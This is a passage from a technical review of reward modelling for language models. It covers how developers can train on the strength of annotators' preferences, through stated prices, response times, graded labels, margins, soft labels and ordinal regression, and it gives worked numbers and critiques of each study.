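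This is the most direct evidence that strength of preference helps to select a model, because the annotators judged the models themselves, but the two kinds of label led to the same choice in 88% of trials. The same team of annotators also gave both the prices and the verdicts on whole models, so if any of them reached a verdict by adding up prices, that would have helped to produce the result. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which could exaggerate the advantage.

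The second experiment trained a real language model, Mistral-7B, on simulated preferences. A reward model built on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B served as the true reward and scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. Ordinary DPO learned from which response in each pair scored higher, while cardinal DPO learned from the difference between the two scores. Cardinal DPO's average gain in true reward over the starting model was 50% larger than ordinary DPO's.

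Cardinal DPO performed better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal DPO would be better even with a tenth of the data, although these step counts support about a seventh. The two methods ranked pairs about equally well when the true gap in reward was small, and cardinal DPO did better when the gap was medium or large. The labels had no human error, and the reward that produced them also graded the results. The experiment therefore measures the value of exact labels, which no annotator can supply.

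For the third experiment, they repeated the training with the human judgements:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

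The AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. Arena-Hard measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's.

Consistent with the theory, Cardinal DPO gained where annotators had named large amounts and lost on style, for which they presumably would not pay much. A developer who wants those gains would have to accept the loss on style or collect more data.

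But both models' scores are very low. They ranked held-out pairs barely better than chance, and substantive pairs worse than chance. The 55% relative gain on Arena-Hard is a gain of 2.1 percentage points.

The results also depend heavily on $\beta$. Cardinal DPO ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly with $\beta$ at 0.01, 51.6% at 0.1 and 34.0% at 0.25. Ordinary DPO ranked 50.0%, 51.1% and 34.0% correctly at the same settings. When pairs were weighted by their stated amounts, cardinal DPO did better at all three settings. These results support the claim that cardinal DPO improves on ordinary DPO, but they give little indication of how large the improvement would be in a well-tuned system.

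### Whether the stated amounts refute the Bradley-Terry model

Whitfill and Slocum also use the distribution of the amounts as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. They argue that the model implies a logistic distribution of values, but the normalised amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the noise in each judgement is logistic. It does not assume that the reward gaps between responses follow a logistic distribution across pairs, and that distribution depends on which pairs a developer collects. For example, if every pair had a gap of 1 or −1, the model could still hold exactly, with people choosing the better response 73% of the time.

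The argument fails even if each stated amount is a true gap plus logistic noise, because the spread of the amounts would then reflect both the gaps and the noise, and their sum need not be logistic. Testing whether the noise is logistic would take many judgements of the same pair.

They also found that, on held-out pairs, the implicit gaps from cardinal DPO predicted the stated amounts with a mean squared error 56% lower than those from ordinary DPO. If the amounts had been pure noise, training on them should not have helped, so they contain information that the choices lack. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret, because cardinal DPO is trained to minimise squared error.

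### Whether stated amounts measure value

The annotators never paid anything, so their answers may show what economists call hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis for the view that this difference is usually not large.

Exaggeration would matter only if annotators exaggerated some prices more than others. An annotator can name a high price for safety without having to pay it, and doing so may seem responsible. If annotators tripled their prices for safety and were accurate about style, a safety improvement would outweigh three times as many stylistic ones as it should.

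It is also unclear whether annotators are pricing the benefit to themselves or to the person who asked. An annotator who doesn't need a painkiller might pay almost nothing to learn the safe dose, or might pay a great deal on that person's behalf.

Even when annotators sincerely report what they would pay for a better answer, the amounts measure value only if each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last. Suppose an annotator has $100 and the value of money to them is the logarithm of the amount they have left. Spending $10 reduces that value by $\ln(100/90)$, or 0.105, and spending $90 reduces it by $\ln(100/10)$, or 2.30. An improvement priced at $90 is therefore worth about 22 times as much to this annotator as one priced at $10, although its price is only 9 times as high. The distortion is small for improvements priced at a few dollars and largest for those such as correcting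 a lethal dose, where the annotator's budget limits the price.

### Response time

Recording how long each choice takes requires no extra work from annotators. Psychologists have long observed that people tend to choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the options are nearly equal. According to the drift-diffusion model, this happens because a person accumulates evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. That takes longer when the options are close, because the evidence keeps changing direction instead of mostly favouring one of them.

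Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of the model. The evidence after time $\tau$ is

$$E(\tau) = \Delta\,\tau + B(\tau),$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $B(\tau)$ is random noise with variance $\tau$. The person chooses the first response when the evidence reaches $a$ and the second when it reaches $-a$. The threshold $a$ represents caution. The model then gives

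$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(2a\Delta), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a \tanh(a\Delta)}{\Delta},$$

where $T$ is the decision time and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. The choices alone therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model. With $a$ set to 1:

| Gap $\Delta$ | Choice rate for the better response | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
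| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 99.99999% | 0.13 |

When the gap is large, doubling it hardly changes the choice rate but still halves the average decision time. Telling a gap of 4 from a gap of 8 by choices alone would take thousands of judgements, but if the model is right, a few dozen decision times could be enough.

To recover the gap, code the choice as $Y = 1$ for the first response and $Y = -1$ for the second. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives

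$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{\Delta}{a}.$$

Under this formula, if annotators are twice as cautious about medical questions as about limericks, the recovered medical gaps are too small by a factor of two. Uneven caution can therefore make the unit of reward differ between prompts, just as an uneven noise scale does.

Response speed, like choice rates, may reflect how easy a difference is to see. An annotator may notice a typo at once but take a minute to find a wrong dosage. When choices are nearly unanimous, response times help to tell large gaps in preference apart, but they don't show whether a quick choice reflects an important difference or just an easily seen one.

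With $a = 1$, the simplest loss based on the formula is $(Y - \Delta\,\hat t)^2$, where $\hat t$ is an estimate of the average time for each pair. Any error in $\hat t$ directly affects the estimated gap. If $\hat t$ is 10% too low, the gap comes out 11% too high.

Sawarni and colleagues avoid most of this error by first fitting a rough gap $\tilde\Delta$, for example from the choices alone. They then minimise

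$$L = \left(Y - (T - \hat t)\,\tilde\Delta - \Delta\,\hat t\right)^2.$$

The added term uses the observed time $T$ to correct the estimate. If $\Delta^*$ and $t^*$ are the true gap and the true average time, unlimited data give

$$\Delta = \Delta^* + \frac{(t^* - \hat t)(\Delta^* - \tilde\Delta)}{\hat t}.$$

The two errors now multiply, so each matters only to the extent that the other is present. If the true gap is 1 and both estimates are 10% too low, the final error is about 1%. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

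For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from learning on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error when response times are included grows only polynomially. Training with their loss also outperformed training on choices alone in every experiment, but all the response times were simulated. Even in a test on real images, a scoring model supplied the true rewards and the drift-diffusion process generated both the choices and the times. These experiments show that the method works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

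In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 30 students each made 30 choices between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The best model used both response time and the time spent looking at each feature of the contracts. It predicted 82% of held-out choices correctly, about 11 percentage points more than a model that used choices alone. One variant that added only response time did slightly worse than the choices-only model.

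Each contract was a list of six numbers, so reading took little time. Chatbot responses can run to hundreds of words, and annotators often have to answer other questions too. MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons, recorded the total time annotators spent on each item, including time spent justifying their answers. *ResponseRank* found that these times had a typical correlation of 0.47 with text length for a given annotator. Their correlation with agreement between annotators was only −0.08, so faster choices were barely more likely to match other people's.

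### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (December 2025) introduced a method of the same name that makes weaker assumptions. It doesn't need a formula that relates time to reward. It only needs shorter times to indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar judgements, and it works with any other signal that can put comparisons in order of strength. The steps are:

1. Group the comparisons by annotator, so that a fast worker's times don't count as stronger preferences than a slow worker's. Text length or other conditions can define smaller groups.
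2. Write each comparison with the preferred response first, so that its gap should be positive.
3. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, for example from the shortest time to the longest.
4. Add an element with a fixed score of zero to the bottom of each ranking.
5. Train the reward model so that the predicted gaps reproduce the rankings.

The last step uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the top item, then of the best remaining one, and so on. For two comparisons with predicted gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$, the probability that the first ranks above the second and both rank above zero is

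$$P = \frac{e^{g_1}}{e^{g_1} + e^{g_2} + 1} \cdot \frac{e^{g_2}}{e^{g_2} + 1}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If an annotator took 1.2 seconds over the first comparison and 2.3 seconds over the second, gaps of 1.7 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.87. Swapping the gaps raises the loss to 1.76. The model predicts both choices correctly either way, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would be the same.

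The zero element penalises negative gaps, which occur when the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. In a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix comparisons with and without a strength signal. The zero represents no gap between two responses and does not show whether either response is good.

The two comparisons in a ranking can come from different prompts, so the method can use information that ordinary comparisons lack, for example that an improvement to a medical answer is larger than an improvement to a limerick. The accuracy of this information depends on the signal used to rank the comparisons.

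In synthetic tests with 50 training comparisons, *ResponseRank* simulated response times in three ways and gave each of five groups its own random speed. The method matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. With all the data, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.1% when the labels and times were noise-free, and from 76.3% to 77.7% when a drift-diffusion process generated them. The correlation between learned and true distances rose from 0.53 to 0.67 in the noise-free case.

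These gains depended on grouping the comparisons sensibly and on the times being informative. When the method ranked all the comparisons together despite the different speeds, its accuracy in the noise-free case was 73.3%, worse than ignoring the times. With randomly shuffled times, it was 69.0%.

The language-model experiments used MultiPref, which contains 10,461 pairs of responses with four judgements each from a pool of 227 annotators. Annotators also marked each preference as slight or clear. The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using one randomly chosen judgement per pair for the direction of the preference, and varied the signal that ranked the comparisons. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark with prompts from outside the training data:

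| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Slight or clear preference | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Response time did no better than a random order. The annotators' own grades gave a gain of 0.6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. A scale with only two degrees leaves few usable rankings, and a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different grade.

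Agreement among annotators gave the clearest improvement. Each clear preference counts as 1 and each slight one as 0.5, and a pair's agreement score is the total for one response minus the total for the other, divided by four. If three annotators clearly prefer one response and the fourth slightly prefers the other, the score is $(3 - 0.5)/4$, or about 0.63.

With this signal, the model matched the Bradley-Terry baseline using about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four judgements instead of one, so it took about 2.8 times as many judgements in total. A developer paying for judgements might do better to spend the money on new pairs. For a dataset that already has several judgements per pair, the ranking method seems worthwhile. Using the average of the same four judgements as a target probability in the Bradley-Terry loss produced no clear gain.

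Agreement is still a form of consistency, so using it to measure how much people care has the same weaknesses. RewardBench 2 also tests whether a model identifies the better response, not whether its reward gaps are the right size. Some of the improvement may come from giving less weight to labels on which annotators disagreed, which would make the ranking more accurate even if agreement were unrelated to how much people cared.

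## Training on graded labels

A label such as "significantly better" has to be converted to a number before a training loss can use it. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep which response the annotator preferred and discard how strongly they preferred it. Developers who keep the strength of preference have mostly added a margin, a weight, a soft label or a set of learned thresholds to the Bradley-Terry loss.

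Suppose an annotator has marked one response significantly better than another, and the reward model currently gives the pair a gap $g$ of 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31. The magnitude of its slope, $1-\sigma(1)$ or 0.27, determines how strongly a training step pushes the gap upwards. Both numbers would be the same if the annotator had chosen "slightly better" instead.

### Margins

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap:

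$$L = -\log \sigma(g - m).$$

Adding a margin of 3 raises the loss for the example pair from 0.31 to 2.13 and the slope from 0.27 to 0.88. The reward gap must now be 4, rather than 1, for the loss to be 0.31.

A margin of 3 does not set a target of 3, though. The slope is $\sigma(m-g)$, which is above zero for every gap, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. As with plain choices, something else has to stop the growth. For a pair judged once, the ridge penalty from the earlier example leads to these gaps:

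| Label | Margin | Gap with $\lambda$ = 0.1 | Gap with $\lambda$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Better | 2 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

The gaps follow the order of the graded labels, which plain choices could not have provided. Their sizes depend on both the margins and the penalty. The top gap is twice as large as the bottom one in one column and 1.6 times as large in the other.

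With a margin, reward gaps also stop matching choice rates. Suppose 60% of annotators choose response A and 40% choose B, and all of them mark their choice "significantly better". The ordinary loss is lowest at a gap of 0.4. With a margin of 3, it is lowest at a gap of 2.3, which in the Bradley-Terry model would mean that 91% of people choose A.

Meta's researchers found that margins made their helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses clearly differed. Larger margins reduced accuracy on pairs of similar responses and pushed scores towards the extremes. The final model correctly ranked 80.7% of held-out pairs in which annotators had marked one response "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better". The researchers thought accuracy on clearly different pairs mattered most for improving the chatbot.

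Meta then dropped the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it helped less once the team had more data. If the team measured improvement by ranking accuracy, as it had for Llama 2, this is only weak evidence about whether margins made the sizes of the reward gaps more meaningful.

### Weights

HelpSteer2's developers multiplied the loss by a weight $w$ of 3, 2 or 1:

$$L = -w \log \sigma(g).$$

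For the example pair, a weight of 3 gives a loss of 0.94 and a slope of 0.81, the same as including the pair in the dataset three times. If no other label contradicts the pair's label, the loss still has no minimum, and the weight only makes the gap grow faster.

Weights matter more when labels conflict. Suppose one annotator marks a short answer much better than a long one, while two others mark the long answer slightly better. Without weights, the loss is lowest when the long answer's reward is higher by $\ln 2$ (0.69). With weights, the totals are 3 for the short answer and 2 for the long one, and the loss is lowest when the short answer's reward is higher by $\ln(3/2)$ (0.41). One strong preference can therefore outweigh two slight ones, which would be right if "much better" means at least twice as large an improvement as "slightly better".

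The learned gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two total weights, so it depends mainly on how far the labels agree and still doesn't measure strength of preference. If three annotators all call one limerick slightly better than another, nothing in the loss limits the gap, and it can be far larger than 0.41.

### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the certain choice with a probability $p$:

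$$L = -p \log \sigma(g) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-g).$$

This loss does set a target. Its slope is zero when $\sigma(g) = p$, so it is lowest at $g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Afsharrad and colleagues, who trace the method to Apple's 2024 language models, give an example with four probabilities:

| Label | Soft label | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
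| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The example pair has a loss of 0.36. Training increases its reward gap, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap has a magnitude of 0.22. If the gap were 4, training would reduce it.

Soft labels can correct some of the errors that come from treating consistent preferences as strong ones. In an earlier example, training on plain choices gave the same reward gap of 4 for a pair that differed in a typo and a pair that differed in dangerous medical advice. If annotators mark the first pair "slightly better" and the second "significantly better", training on soft labels gives gaps of 1.10 and 2.94.

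The annotators determined which of these two gaps is larger, but the developer chose their sizes. The top target in the table is 4.8 times the bottom one. With the same labels, if the developer had used 0.99 instead of 0.95, the top target would be 4.60, or 7.4 times the bottom one.

*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a version in which the preference data includes the probabilities, so the developer no longer chooses the scale. But if the probabilities record how often judges agree, the reward gap again measures consistency among judges.

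### Learning the thresholds

Ordinal regression estimates the boundaries between degrees from the labels themselves. In the model that Afsharrad and colleagues use, an annotator perceives the gap plus some logistic noise, and picks the label for the interval in which the result falls. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 have seven labels, from −3 to +3, so there are six thresholds. In the symmetric version, the three below zero mirror the three above it, $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$. The probabilities of the two strongest labels for the first response are

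$$P(\text{much better}) = \sigma(g-\zeta_3), \qquad P(\text{better}) = \sigma(\zeta_3-g)-\sigma(\zeta_2-g).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label that the annotator chose.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1 and 4. A pair with a gap of 1 then has a 5% chance of the label "much better", 45% of "better", 12% of "slightly better" and 20% of "about equal". In the remaining 18% of cases, the annotator prefers the other response. The next table compares the losses for this pair when the label is "much better" and when it is "slightly better". A negative push in the table lowers the gap.

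| Method | Loss, top degree | Push | Loss, slightly better | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin of 3 or 1 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Weight of 3 or 1 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Soft label of 0.95 or 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Ordinal regression | 3.05 | 0.95 | 2.10 | −0.12 |

Ordinal regression has higher losses partly because it predicts one of seven labels. Only ordinal regression pushes the gap down when the label is "slightly better", because its loss for a middle degree is lowest halfway between that degree's thresholds, here at 0.75. For the top degree, its formula is the same as a margin loss with margin $\zeta_3$, so it learns the margin from data but still has no upper target for the strongest preferences.

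The data can determine the thresholds because thousands of labels share the same few. If annotators rarely choose "slightly better" for pairs of intermediate quality, the fitted interval for that label will be narrow. But if annotators apply looser standards to limericks than to medical answers, shared thresholds will make the estimated gaps between limericks too large.

The scale can also grow without limit, as it does with separable binary data. For example, if the thresholds for the label "better" are 1 and 4, a reward gap of 2.5 gives that label a probability of 64% and a loss of 0.45. Doubling the gap and the thresholds raises the probability to 91% and lowers the loss to 0.10. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if some solution puts every training pair in its correct interval, multiplying all its rewards and thresholds by a constant above 1 always lowers the loss, which approaches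 zero as the constant grows.

They prevent this by adding $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss, where $\lambda$ is a constant. Limiting the thresholds also limits the rewards, since the labels tie the two together. Without the penalty, the thresholds grew throughout training. With $\lambda$ at 1 they settled within the first 100,000 steps, and with $\lambda$ at 0.1 they jumped suddenly before settling. The best value of $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset. The labels therefore determine the relative positions of the thresholds, and the penalty helps set the unit.

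Developers can also label individual responses with ordered quality levels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to give each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. With comparisons alone, training tends to push chosen responses towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom, so the ratings carry no new information about quality. Labelling responses "good", "normal" or "bad" supplies that information. Adding these labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and 0.7 percentage points, but accuracy is a poor test of whether the ratings are at the right level.

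### How well ordinal regression ranks responses

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, each on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3. They compared the margin, weight and soft-label losses with three kinds of ordinal regression. The first had symmetric thresholds, and the second learned all six thresholds separately. The third, the all-threshold loss, adds up a separate logistic penalty for each threshold, so the total is larger for a prediction several degrees from the label than for one a single degree away.

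RM-Bench and RewardBench test whether a reward model identifies the better of two responses. Averaged over the six combinations of base model and dataset, the results were:

| Loss | RM-Bench | Best of the six losses | RewardBench | Best of the six losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 1 time | 75.4% | 0 times |
| Weight | 62.0% | 0 times | 76.8% | 2 times |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 0 times | 73.8% | 1 time |
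| Ordinal, symmetric | 63.8% | 4 times | 78.5% | 3 times |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds | 60.1% | 0 times | 75.1% | 0 times |
| All-threshold | 60.7% | 1 time | 75.3% | 0 times |

The symmetric version had the highest average on both benchmarks. It led the margin loss by only 1 percentage point on RM-Bench, where it did worse in two of the six combinations. On RewardBench it led by about 3 points and never did worse. With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, for example, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for the margin loss, but on RM-Bench it scored 65.1% and the margin loss scored 65.7%.

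Learning the thresholds did not consistently help, since the other two ordinal losses did no better on average than weighting the pairs. Nearly every model scored close to the 50% expected by chance on RM-Bench's maths and code questions, so the benchmark's totals mostly reflect the chat and safety questions.

Each result also comes from one training run. In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved a share of the training labels up or down by one degree. On RewardBench, the symmetric version scored 84.3% with clean labels, 82.8% with a quarter of the labels moved, 80.8% with three quarters moved and 84.6% with all of them moved. More errors should not have raised the score by nearly 4 points, so some of this variation is probably chance, and differences of 2 or 3 points between losses may be too.

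They interpret the experiment as showing that the learned thresholds absorb annotators' biases. But moving a label by one degree never reverses a preference. At most, it turns a slight preference into "about equal" or the other way round, so it is unsurprising that the model could still learn which response was better. When they replaced labels with random ones, which does reverse preferences, the score fell to 80.4% with a quarter replaced and 75.7% with half.

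None of these comparisons includes the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they don't show how much the degrees of preference contribute. A separate test with Llama and HelpSteer2 does include it. On RewardBench, the plain model misranked 433 pairs and the symmetric ordinal model misranked 282, or 35% fewer. This suggests that the ordinal method can improve a ranking, though the penalty on the thresholds may account for some of the improvement.

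### Predicting the degree

Afsharrad and colleagues tested strength more directly by checking whether reward models could predict the degree of preference that annotators chose on 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2. The margin, weight and soft-label losses have no thresholds, so the researchers froze the reward models trained with those losses and fitted thresholds to their reward gaps.

| Loss | Exactly right | Within one degree | Average error in degrees |
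|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Margin | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft label | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

Ordinal regression clearly performed best. This is the strongest evidence that the gaps between its rewards contain information about strength of preference, because the model was tested against annotators' labels on pairs it had not seen.

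The size of its lead is less certain because the researchers fitted the extra thresholds on the same pairs used to train the reward models. Reward models tend to produce larger score gaps on training pairs than on new ones, so thresholds fitted to those gaps may be too far apart for new pairs. The model with the margin loss was within one degree 77.8% of the time on the training pairs and 48.7% on new pairs. The weighted model's 37.1% is no better than picking one of the seven labels at random, which would be within one degree 29% to 43% of the time, depending on how common each label is. Fitting the thresholds on separate pairs would have been a fairer test.

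### Whether the mistakes became smaller

Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how far off each model's scores were when it misranked a pair. On RewardBench, the plain Bradley-Terry model scored the worse response 3.83 higher on average, while the symmetric ordinal model scored it 0.50 higher. They report this as an 87% reduction in error severity and describe the remaining errors as ambiguous cases.

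The percentage means little by itself because it compares raw gaps from two models whose scores may be on different scales. The threshold penalty limits one model's scores but not the plain model's. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would give the two models the same average error without changing any ranking.

The ratio of a model's largest errors to its average error does not depend on the model's unit, and it was about the same for both models. The plain model's largest errors were about 20, or 5.2 times its average, and the ordinal model's were about 2.5, or 5.0 times its average. A better comparison would divide each model's average error by the typical size of its gaps.

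Both models assume logistic noise of the same size, so their scores have the same unit in principle. A gap of 3.83 in favor of the wrong answer then means 98% confidence in that answer, and a gap of 0.50 means 62%. In that sense the plain model was badly overconfident. But a developer can reduce overconfidence without graded labels by dividing the scores by a constant chosen on held-out comparisons. In reinforcement learning, changing $\beta$ has the same effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the ordinal model would still make smaller errors after such a correction.

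### Margins that developers calculate

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response costs money, and some developers calculate margins instead. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) uses reward models trained on the comparisons to estimate the strength of each preference, then gives stronger preferences larger margins. On the pairs with the strongest estimated preferences, margins alone improved results only slightly, and combining them with soft labels worked better. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the margin according to the reward model's confidence, as a cheaper alternative to human annotation.

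Such margins cannot add information about strength of preference that the comparisons lack. Ann and Bob from the earlier example made identical choices, so they would get identical margins. The calculation can still improve a ranking, for instance by combining evidence from many similar pairs or by giving doubtful labels less weight.

The adaptive margin in Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, a work on role-playing chatbots published in May 2025, comes from the language model inside the reward model. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that this language model gives to a response. The margin is

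$$m = \log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x).$$

The margin is 2 if the language model gives the chosen response 7.4 times the probability of the rejected one, and −2 if the ratio is reversed. When the reward gap is 1, a margin of −2 reduces the size of the gradient on the gap from 0.27 to 0.05, so a label that contradicts the language model's probabilities has little effect on training.

This margin does add information that the comparisons lack, because it uses what the language model has learned about text. But how likely a text is differs from how much anyone prefers it. The logarithm is also a sum over words, so a long rejected response will usually have a larger margin than a short one. Fang and colleagues report that their method ranks preferences 13% better than a plain Bradley-Terry model, but it also generates extra training pairs, so the margin may account for only part of the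 gain.

Where the margin comes from can matter a lot when the true size of an error is known. Wang and colleagues train an image model to estimate directions and distances, and calculate the margin from the error in the rejected answer. For distance, they use the logarithm of the ratio between the wrong and the true value, with the ratio capped at 5. If an object is 1 metre away, an answer of 11 metres gets a margin about 17 times as large as an answer of 1.1 metres. An answer of 50 metres gets the same margin as one of 11 metres because both exceed the cap.

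They then kept the rest of the training the same and changed only the margins:

| Margin | Distance questions (MSMU) | Quantitative spatial questions (QSpatial+) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| The same for every pair | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Measured, but shuffled between pairs | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| Estimated by a reward model | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Measured | 62.5% | 64.4% |

Shuffling the margins, which assigns the same values to the wrong pairs, removed most of the benefit. Estimated margins helped, though less than measured ones. The reported MSMU distance scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a 40-question test, so the last two rows may differ by only two answers on it. The order is the same on QSpatial+, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Chatbot developers rarely have an objective measurement of how much better one response is than another, so their nearest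 substitute is a degree of preference stated by an annotator.

### Margins and uneven noise

Even with human labels, a developer has to decide what a degree measures. "Better" could mean an improvement of a certain size, or an improvement that is clear relative to the noise on that prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, published in September 2026, test both interpretations. They take the margin from annotators' labels, with values proportional to 1, 2 and 3, and add a learned scale $q(x)$ for each prompt. The loss is $-\log\sigma$ of one of these scores:

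$$\frac{g - m}{q(x)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{g}{q(x)} - m.$$

With a margin of 2 and a scale of 2, the left-hand score becomes positive once the gap exceeds 2. The right-hand score needs a gap of more than 4, because its margin is measured in noise units. If the labels follow the left-hand interpretation, they could in principle reveal a prompt's noise scale, which plain choices cannot do.

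Khorasani and colleagues work out when this is possible. Suppose an annotator marks A slightly better than B, B slightly better than C, and A slightly better than C, each with a margin of 1. The gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. If we add the left-hand scores for A over B and B over C, then subtract the score for A over C, the gaps cancel and $-1/q(x)$ remains, so the three scores determine $q(x)$. If the margin for A over C were 2, the margins would cancel too, and any scale would fit.

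Known margins determine the noise scale exactly when they cannot be written as differences between fixed numbers attached to the responses. This rules out the common method of subtracting one response's rating from the other's. In Lambert's example, two responses are rated 5 and 2, and the difference, 3, is the margin. Such margins always sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, so they cannot determine the noise scale.

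Real datasets hardly ever meet the condition. Most prompts have a single pair of responses, and one comparison of that pair is never enough. Two comparisons of the same pair can be enough if their labels differ. Khorasani and colleagues trained on 22,756 prompts from HelpSteer3 and 6,765 from HelpSteer2. Twelve of the HelpSteer3 prompts met the condition, 11 of them through differing labels on the same pair, and none of the HelpSteer2 prompts did. Even for those 12, the labels do not directly give the scores that the calculation requires.

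Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate the scale with a small network that shares information between prompts. They train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and use each policy to measure gaps on the remaining fifth. The network then learns to predict, from features of a prompt, how far those gaps fall short of the margins or exceed them. Its output stays between 0.5 and 2 and has a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts. They caution that the estimated scale may reflect errors in the auxiliary policies as well as noise in the annotations.

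They trained two sizes of Llama model on HelpSteer3. A separate reward model then judged their answers to 800 prompts against those of ordinary DPO:

| Training loss | Win rate, 1B model | Win rate, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Margins only | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Scale applied to the gap only | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Scale applied to gap and margin | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| The same, with rewards divided by response length | 61.5% | 65.3% |

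The 95% confidence intervals extend about 3.4 percentage points either side, so margins alone made no detectable difference for the smaller model and a modest one for the larger. The two ways of applying the scale ranked in opposite orders, so it remains unclear what annotators mean by a degree. Dividing by length helped most when the method also learned a scale. The length-normalised 8B model won 56.6% of the time with a constant scale, compared with 65.3% with a learned one. These results again come from single training runs, and learning the scale requires training five extra policies.

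Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether the degrees in HelpSteer3 predict whether a new annotator will agree. They held out one annotator's judgement of each pair and kept only cases where all the others preferred the same response. When the others' average degree was 1.5 or lower, the held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When it was 2.5 or higher, the held-out annotator agreed in all 2,065 cases. Stronger labels therefore carry information about how consistently people choose. However, the same pattern would appear whether annotators used strong labels for larger improvements or for differences that are easier to see.

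## Training on tie labels

A plain comparison dataset can't record that an annotator saw no difference between two responses, because every entry needs a chosen and a rejected response. Developers often leave such pairs out. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO only on pairs labelled "better" or "significantly better", and the Qwen2 team paired the highest-scoring of several responses with the lowest-scoring. Other projects make annotators choose anyway or, like Christiano and colleagues, count a tie as half a vote for each response. *TasteRoute* (2026), on choosing between video generators, still counts ties as half-votes.

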